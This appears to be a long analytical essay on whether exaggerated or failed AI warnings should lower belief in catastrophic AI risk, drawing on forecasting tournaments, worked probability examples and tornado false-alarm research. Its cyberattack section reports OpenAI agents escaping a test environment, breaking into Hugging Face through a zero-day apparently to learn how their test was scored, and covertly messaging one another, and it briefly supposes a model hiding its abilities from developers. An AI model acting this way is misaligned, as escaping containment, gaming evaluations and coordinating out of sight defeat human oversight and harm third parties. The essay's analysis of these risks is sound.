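Google's figure for Gemini's water use is at least 38 times lower than the estimate by Li, Ren and colleagues, but the two are not directly comparable. Li, Ren and colleagues included water used to generate electricity, while Google counted only water used at the data centre. Gemini also ran on newer, more efficient equipment. The older estimate may have been reasonable for the system it described, but people exaggerate when they apply it to every chatbot several years later.

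Some claims were wrong. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao wrote that a data centre planned in Chile would use about a thousand times as much water as the local population. The writer Andy Masley noticed that this figure was about a thousand times too high because of a confusion between litres and cubic metres, and Hao corrected it.

The most dramatic claims about individual requests and the Chilean site were exaggerated, but a data centre can still be a serious burden on a small place. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water consumed in The Dalles, a town in Oregon. Li, Ren and colleagues also forecast that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water worldwide in 2027, including water that power stations take in and later return to rivers. It is too early to judge that forecast.

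### Autonomous cyberattacks

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. This warning is hard to check because attackers rarely explain which tools they used. The agency was more cautious about fully automated advanced attacks, which its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged unlikely before 2027.

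Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the first publicly known case, from July 2026. OpenAI's agents began to escape from a closed test environment on 9 July, and two days later they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One method was to exploit a "zero-day", a software flaw that has no fix because the software's makers don't know about it. OpenAI did not notice for several days.

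British intelligence agencies use "unlikely" for a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, so an attack in 2026 does not prove that the agency's forecast was unreasonable. But the agency did offer official reassurance about such an attack, and one then happened.

Some people soon called the attack a marketing stunt. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that OpenAI lost control of its models, attacked a partner and drew police attention, and he doubts that any publicity was worth that. He is surely right that the attack was real, and OpenAI's negligence is a much simpler explanation than a conspiracy.

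Others objected that the agents had no intentions and were only following their instructions or imitating hacking stories in their training data. Neither objection makes such an attack less dangerous, because a company whose files are stolen is harmed just as much either way. The objections matter more for deciding who is to blame, and Newton agrees that OpenAI is responsible for what its models do.

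A better-founded dispute is over what the agents were trying to achieve. Newton wrote that they broke in to steal the answers to their test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. METR also found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The attack looks less like a simple theft in light of these findings, and the coordination between agents is arguably more worrying.

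Some experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had adequate safeguards. It did not answer Newton's question about this in July. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it placed a model called GPT-6 Astra at that level.

The incident also showed a drawback of precaution. Hugging Face could not use the best American models to defend itself and used Chinese ones instead, because the Trump administration had made companies restrict what the American models could do in cybersecurity.

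The warning that AI would soon be able to attack a real company without human direction has come true. Warnings that such attacks would bring down hospitals or power grids have not come true, and the Hugging Face attack is only indirect evidence for them.

### David Sacks and the rapid take-off

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces his statement with approval. Unlike many critics, Sacks said which prediction he meant. Doomers had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence.

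He did not say who had predicted this or when it was supposed to happen. Bostrom discussed the possibility at length in *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction by AI, has argued for decades that self-improvement could be very fast. But both were mainly describing what might follow once a machine became good enough at AI research. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, did give dates around 2001, guessing that the AI it hoped to build would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published that April by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, put the decisive stage in 2027.

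Sacks' main evidence was that the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were good at different things. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, he concluded that domination by one model now looked far-fetched. His evidence shows that no rapid take-off had happened by August 2025. It is weaker evidence about the future, since competitors could stay close together until one pulled away. Sacks admitted that the situation could change.

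His point about competition has held up well, as no company has left the others far behind. When Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, announced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

Other parts of his argument look weaker now. Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that people had to prompt them heavily and check what they produced. In September 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic said that Claude was leading about a quarter of the work on its next models. Anthropic had put the share below 1% in February. The number deserves some suspicion because Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and people still supervise the work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing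 an assigned goal, but nobody had told them to break into another company.

Sacks also answered only one version of the catastrophic warning. Competition makes it less likely that a single AI will dominate the world but does not make each competing AI safe, and OpenAI had plenty of close rivals when its agents escaped. He was right that a rapid take-off had not happened. That counts against the Singularity Institute's old forecast, which he did not mention, but not against forecasts that gave a later date or none.

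### A search for failed predictions of catastrophe

Around the start of 2025, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety grew tired of reading that its advocates had cried wolf and looked for the evidence. The blogger first checked several well-known accusations, none of which cited a specific prediction, and then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false.

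Nobody sent one that met this standard, although several people suggested near-cases.

- A 2023 report by The Future Society, a nonprofit, classed models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ computing operations as potential existential risks if seriously misaligned. Developers had already passed the lower limit. Meta had openly released such a model, Llama 2-70B, that summer.
- The protest group StopAI had supposedly claimed that any model above 10²³ operations might cause extinction, demanded that companies delete them all, and later removed the claim from its website. The blogger could not verify this but found it believable.
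- Yudkowsky has suggested that disaster could come at almost any time, but in recent years he has repeatedly refused to say when, so nobody can show that these warnings missed a date. His institute's failed forecast of around 2001 concerned the arrival of superhuman AI, not a catastrophe.

The blogger also rejected the accusation against Geoffrey Hinton. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can fairly say before 2043 that his forecast failed.

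The search's sample was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, and many of them already agreed with the blogger. The search would also have missed predictions that were made in private, or deleted and forgotten. The former OpenAI engineer whom Newport remembers would probably have come close to qualifying. So failed predictions do exist, and the search suggests only that prominent, specific ones are rarer than critics imply.

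The blogger is right that proposing a regulatory threshold is different from predicting a disaster. A town that requires fire alarms in every building with more than ten rooms is not predicting that all those buildings will burn down. But a demand to delete every model above 10²³ operations can be exaggerated even if it contains no forecast. Deleting the models would sacrifice far more than auditing them, so it takes a higher chance of catastrophe to justify it.

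The blogger also thinks it will be fair to accuse the AI safety community of crying wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years. That is a more useful commitment than most people in the debate have made, although ten years without such an AI would be stronger evidence against short timelines than against the danger itself.

### The six cases compared

The six cases are famous because people argued about them, so they are not a random sample. The proportion that were exaggerated may not match the proportion among AI warnings in general. A list of warnings that nobody disputed, or of reassurances that failed, would look different. Forecasters have also often underestimated AI progress.

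The claims also came from different sources. OpenAI, Etzioni, the experts in the World Economic Forum's survey, a group of water researchers, a journalist and a British security agency did not share a method, and most were not talking about extinction. Amodei made two of the warnings and has also given a well-known estimate of the chance of disaster, but both warnings are still unresolved.

| Case | Claim | Stated probability and date | What happened | Verdict |
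|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI: people might misuse it for fake news and spam | None | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Never a prediction of the harm |
| Election deepfakes | Etzioni: a "tsunami of misinformation" | "I expect"; 2024 | Few deceptive cases in 2024, many AI advertisements in 2026 | Exaggerated for 2024 |
| Entry-level jobs | Amodei: half could disappear | "Could"; 2026 to 2030 | A 19% employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | Unresolved |
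| Novices in biology | Amodei: many more people could carry out attacks | "Substantial risk"; 2025 to 2026 | No clear benefit from mid-2025 models in a small trial | Unresolved |
| Water | Hao: a site would use a thousand times as much as local residents | Stated as fact; no date | The comparison used the wrong units | Exaggerated, though some local burdens are real |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | National Cyber Security Centre: AI will worsen attacks, but full automation is unlikely before 2027 | "Almost certainly" by 2026; "unlikely" before 2027 | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Borne out for autonomy, unresolved for large-scale harm |

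## Whether errors about near-term harms carry over to catastrophic risk

Etzioni exaggerated when he forecast a tsunami of misinformation in 2024. His error is a reason to think extinction less likely only if the forecasts of extinction share something with his, such as a source, a causal assumption, or an estimate of how fast AI will improve.

### What two claims can have in common

People who misjudge one danger may misjudge others in the same way, so it matters whether claims about near-term harms and catastrophic risk come from the same source. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives some evidence of this. In a 2022 contest on threats to humanity, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. This could be because they are gloomy by temperament or because they have carefully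 concluded that governments handle emergencies badly. Either way, finding that one of a person's estimates is too high is a reason to suspect the rest. It is a much weaker reason to suspect other people's estimates, and the best-known AI warnings came from many different people.

Claims from different people can still be wrong for the same reason if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose one researcher warns that criminals will soon use AI agents that copy themselves between computers and evade shutdown, and another warns that such agents will eventually take control from humanity. Both assume that AI can learn to copy itself and evade shutdown. If skilled testers spent years trying to get models to do this and never succeeded, both warnings would be less believable.

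Hao's mistaken figure for water use in Chile is unrelated to extinction risk, because no argument for catastrophe depends on how much water a data centre uses.

Whether a failed claim about near-term harms weakens the case for catastrophic risk often depends on why it failed. Amodei warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear by 2030. If the jobs survive because AI agents still can't finish a day's work without help, that is evidence of slow progress, and so against an early catastrophe. If they survive because clients insist on dealing with a person, that is hardly evidence about catastrophe.

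Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people on both sides which near-term events would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, they recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an eight-week project in the spring of 2023. The participants looked for questions that would mostly have answers by 2030, and whose answers would do most to change their estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100. (This meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.)

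One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views, while the worried participants would be reassured if years passed without such demonstrations. AI's near-term effects on the economy were not a strong test for either group.

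Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that even the answer to the METR question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. One reason may be that the two groups already agreed about how capable AI would eventually become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in almost every important part of the economy, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. So if a near-term forecast failed because progress was slow, they would probably change their dates more than their final estimates. The group was small, though, and people may be poor judges of what would change their minds.

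### Careful and careless warners

An example with invented numbers shows how much a poor record can matter when the claims come from the same source. Suppose everyone who issues warnings is either careful or careless. Careful people are right about 50% of their near-term claims, and the catastrophes they warn of have a 10% chance of happening. Careless people are right about 20% of their near-term claims, and the catastrophes they warn of have a 0.1% chance. If a stranger who is equally likely to be either kind warns of a catastrophe, its probability is the average of 10% and 0.1%, or about 5%.

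A listener then checks ten of the stranger's near-term claims and finds that two were right. There are 45 ways to choose two claims from ten, so the chance of this record is

45 × 0.5² × 0.5⁸ = 4.4% for a careful warner, and

45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ = 30.2% for a careless one.

The probability that the stranger is careful therefore falls from 50% to 4.4/(4.4 + 30.2), or 12.7%. The probability of the catastrophe becomes

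0.127 × 10% + 0.873 × 0.1% = 1.4%.

Other records would have given the following results.

| Correct claims out of ten | Chance that the warner is careful | Chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 9.0% |

Two correct claims in ten cut the estimate by nearly three-quarters, yet 1.4% would still justify a precaution with an action threshold of 1%.

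All of the reduction comes from assuming that people who make bad near-term claims are also bad at recognising catastrophes. If the catastrophes that careless people predict had a 5% chance of happening instead of 0.1%, the same record would lower the estimate only from 7.5% to 5.6%. If they had a 10% chance, the record would not change the estimate.

The calculation also treats the ten claims as independent. If they all depended on one forecast, such as that AI would master a certain skill by 2025, and that forecast was wrong, all ten would fail together, but the listener would have discovered only one mistake. A single failure lowers the estimate from 5% to 3.9%, whereas ten independent failures lower it to 0.2%. A critic with a long list of failed AI warnings should therefore check how many separate mistakes it contains.

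### Evidence that does not depend on the warner

The past record of someone who gives a warning affects how much to trust that person's word, so it matters less to a listener who has other evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outside testers find an AI model hiding its abilities from its developers, and that this finding is five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A listener who started at 5% because they had not checked the stranger's record should now put the chance of catastrophe at 21%. One who had checked it and started at 1.4% should now put the chance at 6.4%.

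The second listener ends up less worried because he started out less worried. But the finding multiplies the odds by five for both listeners, since the testers would have found the same thing whoever had given the warning. Similarly, METR's findings about the agents that attacked Hugging Face would be just as informative even if every forecast about election deepfakes had been absurd.

This works only if the evidence is independent. If the stranger had picked the testers, or published only their alarming results, the listener would again be relying on the stranger's judgement and should discount the finding.

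Anyone can in principle check an argument without caring who made it, but most people can't check a long technical one and have to trust somebody who says it is sound. Experts' track records therefore still matter for people who accept the warning about catastrophic risk because experts find the argument convincing. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the worried group gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

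### The patient and the experimental drug

Scott Alexander argues that some warnings that didn't come true were not mistakes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns against any higher dose, but the patient is also fine after 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor's earlier warnings were not failed predictions, because the doctor was only warning that, in the words of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) version, "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now".

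To put numbers on this, suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose. Otherwise it becomes lethal at one of ten increasing doses, each equally likely. This gives twenty equally likely cases: ten in which the drug is harmless, and one for each dose that could be the first to kill. Every safe dose rules out one case, so after k safe doses,

the chance that the drug is dangerous = (10 − k)/(20 − k), and

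the chance that the next dose kills = 1/(20 − k).

| Safe doses so far | Chance that the drug is dangerous | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 17% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

A patient who has taken five safe doses of a drug is right to think it is probably safer than it seemed, but the doctor is also right to worry more about the sixth dose than the first.

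Some readers of Astral Codex Ten thought Alexander had dismissed the failed warnings too easily. One described someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next thousand days, each equally likely. A single uneventful day should hardly change this belief, but after 990 of them the chance that the event is still coming has fallen to about 50%. Failed warnings therefore count as evidence, and how much they count depends on how much of the dangerous range people have already passed through.

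Another reader asked how to do this for AI, where there is no obvious point by which everyone should have died. The answer was that the same mathematics applies once someone picks a scale, but the scale could be time, computing power or the amount of training data. Nobody knows which scale is right or where the danger would lie on it, so nobody can say whether today's models are like the second dose or the ninth.

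The risk rises in the example because each dose is larger than the last. Alexander asks whether the point can be taken too far, and imagines Penny Panic, who says the Republicans will cancel elections if they win. They win, and elections continue. Another Republican victory would be more like repeating the same dose, so each uneventful victory should make the next less frightening, as under Laplace's rule. New AI models are more like rising doses because they are usually more capable than old ones, but people can learn from each model how to defend themselves against the next. One reader suggested that enough well-behaved AIs could stop a bad one trained with ten times the computing power, though another doubted that they would all be trustworthy or on the same side.

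Alexander also thinks it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500. That is plausible, and OpenAI's agents have already hacked a company. This makes it nearly certain that AI will become dangerous, but being dangerous is far short of being able to kill everyone. A doctor knows from experience with other drugs that a large enough dose of almost anything is lethal, but there is no comparable experience with AI.

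### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers have made one attempt to find out whether people who are good at near-term forecasts hold any particular view about catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 0.38% estimate of extinction, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts alone and then in teams. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say.

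The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which the tournament defined as the human population falling below 5,000.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups put almost all of the risk after 2030, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence against either.

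The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how likely participants had considered the AI results that occurred. The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of the near-term ones had answers by mid-2025, according to the Institute.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
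| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. They did not underestimate technological progress in general. For example, both groups were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median superforecaster expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

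If errors about AI's abilities carry over to estimates of extinction risk, they are a reason to worry more. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a survey put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, they put it at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same condition. However, a high score on a mathematics test is far from general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

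The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore provide no evidence that people who fear an AI catastrophe are worse forecasters. They also give little reason to trust the superforecasters' lower estimate on grounds of skill, since experts were about as accurate on questions in their own fields.

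Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their beliefs, and did so more freely when nobody would soon be able to prove them wrong. If so, someone who warns about AI could have a good near-term record and still exaggerate the chance of extinction. But people who sincerely and reasonably thought the danger was decades away would produce the same pattern of forecasts. The sceptics barely changed their minds either, so they may have looked for confirmation too.

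The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction. The median estimate for 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. This is some evidence for the lower estimates if people who understand others' views also judge the future well. However, the top fifth of experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts at length.

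### How much the missing correlation shows

The near-zero correlations are a poor test of whether exaggerated claims about AI's harms discredit the warning about catastrophic risk, because few of the resolved questions concerned such claims. The questions were about bioweapons, energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI's progress. Someone could forecast all of these well and still have exaggerated the effect of deepfakes on elections.

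The questions may also have been too easy to reveal much skill. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended existing trends. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always expects the future to resemble the past would have done well on these questions but would fail to predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

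The sample was also fairly small. A rough calculation suggests that, with 169 people, a true correlation of 0.2 would reach statistical significance about three times in four, and a correlation of 0.1 only one time in four. The study could easily have missed a weak link between accuracy and views about extinction.

It is also unclear how well the extinction estimates measured what people believed. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An Institute employee thought the tournament participants would be less affected, since many of the experts already had settled opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But if the wording had even a small part of this effect on them, it would have added noise and made any real correlation harder to find.

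The participants may also have been unusual. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who stay in a forecasting contest for months may be more careful than people who issue public warnings about AI.

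The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. They include one on labour force participation in rich countries, which is closer to the near-term harms people argue about. The results will also show whether people who made accurate eight-year forecasts differ from the others in their views on extinction, although eight years is much shorter than the period to 2100.

### Overestimates that scores barely detect

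A longer track record might not help much, because a forecaster can exaggerate rare dangers and still score almost perfectly. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they consider, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

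They then ask how many forecasts it would take for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, requires roughly a hundred million forecasts. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), requires roughly a trillion.

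To see why, let ε be the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events less likely than ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, the better forecaster's average advantage is of the order of ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score, so across all events it is of the order of ε² or ε³. Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores is uncertain by about √(0.1/N). This uncertainty has to be much smaller than the advantage, so N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. With ε = 0.01, that is 10⁸ for the logarithmic score and 10¹² for the Brier score.

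The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters consider different events, so one may be luckier. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough, and they would disagree on only about 1,000 of these. Gross exaggeration is easier to detect from the low forecasts alone. If a person gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, since accurate ones would produce that record only 5% of the time. But nobody has made 300 unrelated forecasts of extinction that anyone could score, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for extinction risk.

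Underestimates are much easier to notice than overestimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 would have lost 3.8 points when it happened, while one who gave it 8.6% would have lost 2.5. If it had not happened, the second forecaster would have lost only 0.07 points more than the first.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this gives uncertain forecasters a reason to choose high numbers. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% will expect the best score from reporting the average, 0.37%, which is nearly four times the middle value. This is a fair explanation of why estimates of small risks tend to look high. But reporting the average isn't clearly a fault, because the average is also the right number for calculating an expected loss.

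Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at ordinary forecasts carries over to forecasts of extinction. They imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record would be no reason to believe the announcement. By the same reasoning, critics can't infer much about a forecast of extinction from the forecaster's mistakes about elections. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, however, that someone who has correctly predicted when AI would reach various milestones is more likely to be right about later ones. If a warning depends on how fast AI will improve, past forecasts of AI progress are therefore more relevant to it than forecasts about deepfakes or water use. The tournament's participants mostly expected too little progress.

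## Whether false alarms make people stop listening

People can reasonably ignore an honest warning. Grace argued that if a wolf attack would be a hundred times as bad for a shepherd as raising an alarm, he should raise it whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. One of her readers replied that the shepherd needs his neighbours to come, and the sheep aren't theirs. Suppose an attack would be only ten times as bad for the neighbours as running up the hill, perhaps because the wolf might go on to their own flocks. They should then come only when the chance is above 10%. So at a 5% chance, the shepherd is right to raise the alarm even though his neighbours are right to stay at home.

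The problem is worse if the neighbours can't tell how worried he is. Say he shouts on a hundred evenings, and the chance of a wolf is 2% on ninety of them and 50% on the other ten. The expected number of wolves is 1.8 on the quieter evenings and 5 on the dangerous ones, so the average shout means a 6.8% chance of a wolf. If he loses 1 unit by shouting, the neighbours lose 1 unit by running, and a run always stops the attack, the expected losses are as follows.

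| What happens | Cost to the shepherd | Cost to the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| He shouts 100 times and they never come | 780 | 68 |
| He shouts 100 times and they always come | 100 | 100 |
| He shouts only on the ten dangerous evenings and they come | 190 | 28 |

The shepherd would most like the neighbours to come every time, but they would lose more by doing that than they lose to the wolves. So they ignore him, even on the evenings when there is a 50% chance of a wolf. He cuts his own losses from 780 to 190 by keeping quiet on the other ninety evenings. Nobody in this example has lied or exaggerated, and the neighbours are behaving rationally.

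He could also pay them to come. At a 5% chance, a run costs the neighbours 1 unit and saves them half a unit on average, but saves him 5. He could cover their half-unit loss and still gain.

### Tornado warnings in the United States

The example shows that people could have good reason to stop listening, but not how often they do. Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of those issued in America are false alarms. Forecasters have long feared that false alarms make the public complacent, and researchers often cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote about the effect in 1984.

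The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for the effect in deaths and injuries. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares tornadoes from 1986 onwards in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after Simmons and Sutter allowed for the strength and frequency of the tornadoes and how much notice people had. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier paper by the two economists for an increase of 29% to 40%. This would be a large effect, but we can't tell from casualty figures whether the victims had ignored a warning.

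Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked people what they had done. They completed 804 interviews after 17 weather events, each within about a month of the event. Where the official false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, that reduction would lower the share to about 66%. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

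People in these counties did not seem to know how many false alarms they had had. More than half the warnings in most of the areas had been false, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"). Their ratings also did not predict what they did, so if false alarms changed their behaviour, it was not because they were consciously keeping count.

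Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found almost the opposite in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four online surveys of about 4,100 adults in twelve south-eastern states. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

| Effect of a false-alarm ratio 10 points higher | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
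|---|---|---|
| Actual ratio in the county | Odds of acting about 18% lower | No significant effect |
| Ratio as people perceived it | No significant effect | Odds of acting about 8% higher |

Lim and colleagues also asked people how a false alarm would affect them. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them. When no tornado came, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than they had felt during the warning. Lim and colleagues conclude that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown", and advise forecasters who are undecided about a warning to issue it.

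### Why the results differ

Neither survey is strong evidence about cause and effect. Everyone in a county has the same official false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews by Trainor and colleagues contain at most 17 different values of it. People in the same county had been through the same storm, and the analysis did not adjust for how strong it was. In two of the 17 cases, Tulsa and Denver, no tornado came. That raised the county's ratio and probably also gave residents less reason to shelter, so a higher ratio would go with less sheltering even if nobody had lost trust. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and Trainor and colleagues call for "significant caution" about the result.

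The surveys by Lim and colleagues have a different weakness. People who follow the weather closely probably notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often, which would make false alarms look helpful. People who took shelter unnecessarily are also more likely to remember the false alarm. There is a hint of the first problem in the data, since people who rated the warnings as highly accurate were also more likely to have acted. This pattern is easier to explain if both answers came from people who pay attention than if accuracy and false alarms both made people more likely to act.

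False alarm rates also varied little among the people surveyed. On average, 87% or 88% of the tornado warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. If trust falls quickly after the first few false alarms and then levels off, comparing counties with rates of 80% and 100% would miss the drop.

Other studies are just as divided, according to the summary by Lim and colleagues. A survey of students in Nebraska found that those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. A study of how people expected to react to tornado warnings found only a very weak relationship, which could have been due to chance. Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service, but so did tornadoes it failed to predict. Forecasters who stay silent to protect their reputation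 can therefore damage it too.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers control how many false alarms people receive. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the 354 participants showed a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size. However, Lim and colleagues note that lowering the proportion of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. A forecaster who becomes somewhat more accurate may therefore regain little trust.

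The studies suggest that false alarms can make people less responsive, but that the effect is usually moderate and sometimes too small to detect. They don't support the idea that an audience stops listening after one or two mistakes. Even in the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people who had not acted on a warning rarely gave distrust as the reason. About 33% of respondents said they had not thought the storm was a threat, 21% relied on past experience, and 11% had doubted that the alert was accurate.

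### From tornadoes to artificial intelligence

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether failed predictions about AI make people less willing to believe later ones, and no poll seems to have followed the same people's trust before and after a prominent prediction failed. A simple experiment would show some participants AI warnings that had not come true, show others warnings that had, and then give both groups the same new warning.

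Commentators have offered impressions instead. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the predictions of AI safety advocates because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reports that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has been surrounded since 2017 by people who say that artificial general intelligence is two years away, and that he counts this as one reason to expect the technology to spread more gradually. Ding is responding sensibly to the repeated failure of one forecast, but he is one person, and his doubts concern timing more than danger.

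Some evidence suggests that the public is still paying attention. In 2023 a writer worried about extinction warned that the alarm had become too loud too early. He feared that by 2028 everyone would remember the fuss as silly, just as the real danger was increasing. Others replied that AI would keep improving visibly enough to prevent this. So far they look right, since Coxon's post drew an enormous audience after years of unfulfilled warnings. But a large audience doesn't show that readers believed the warning or acted on it.

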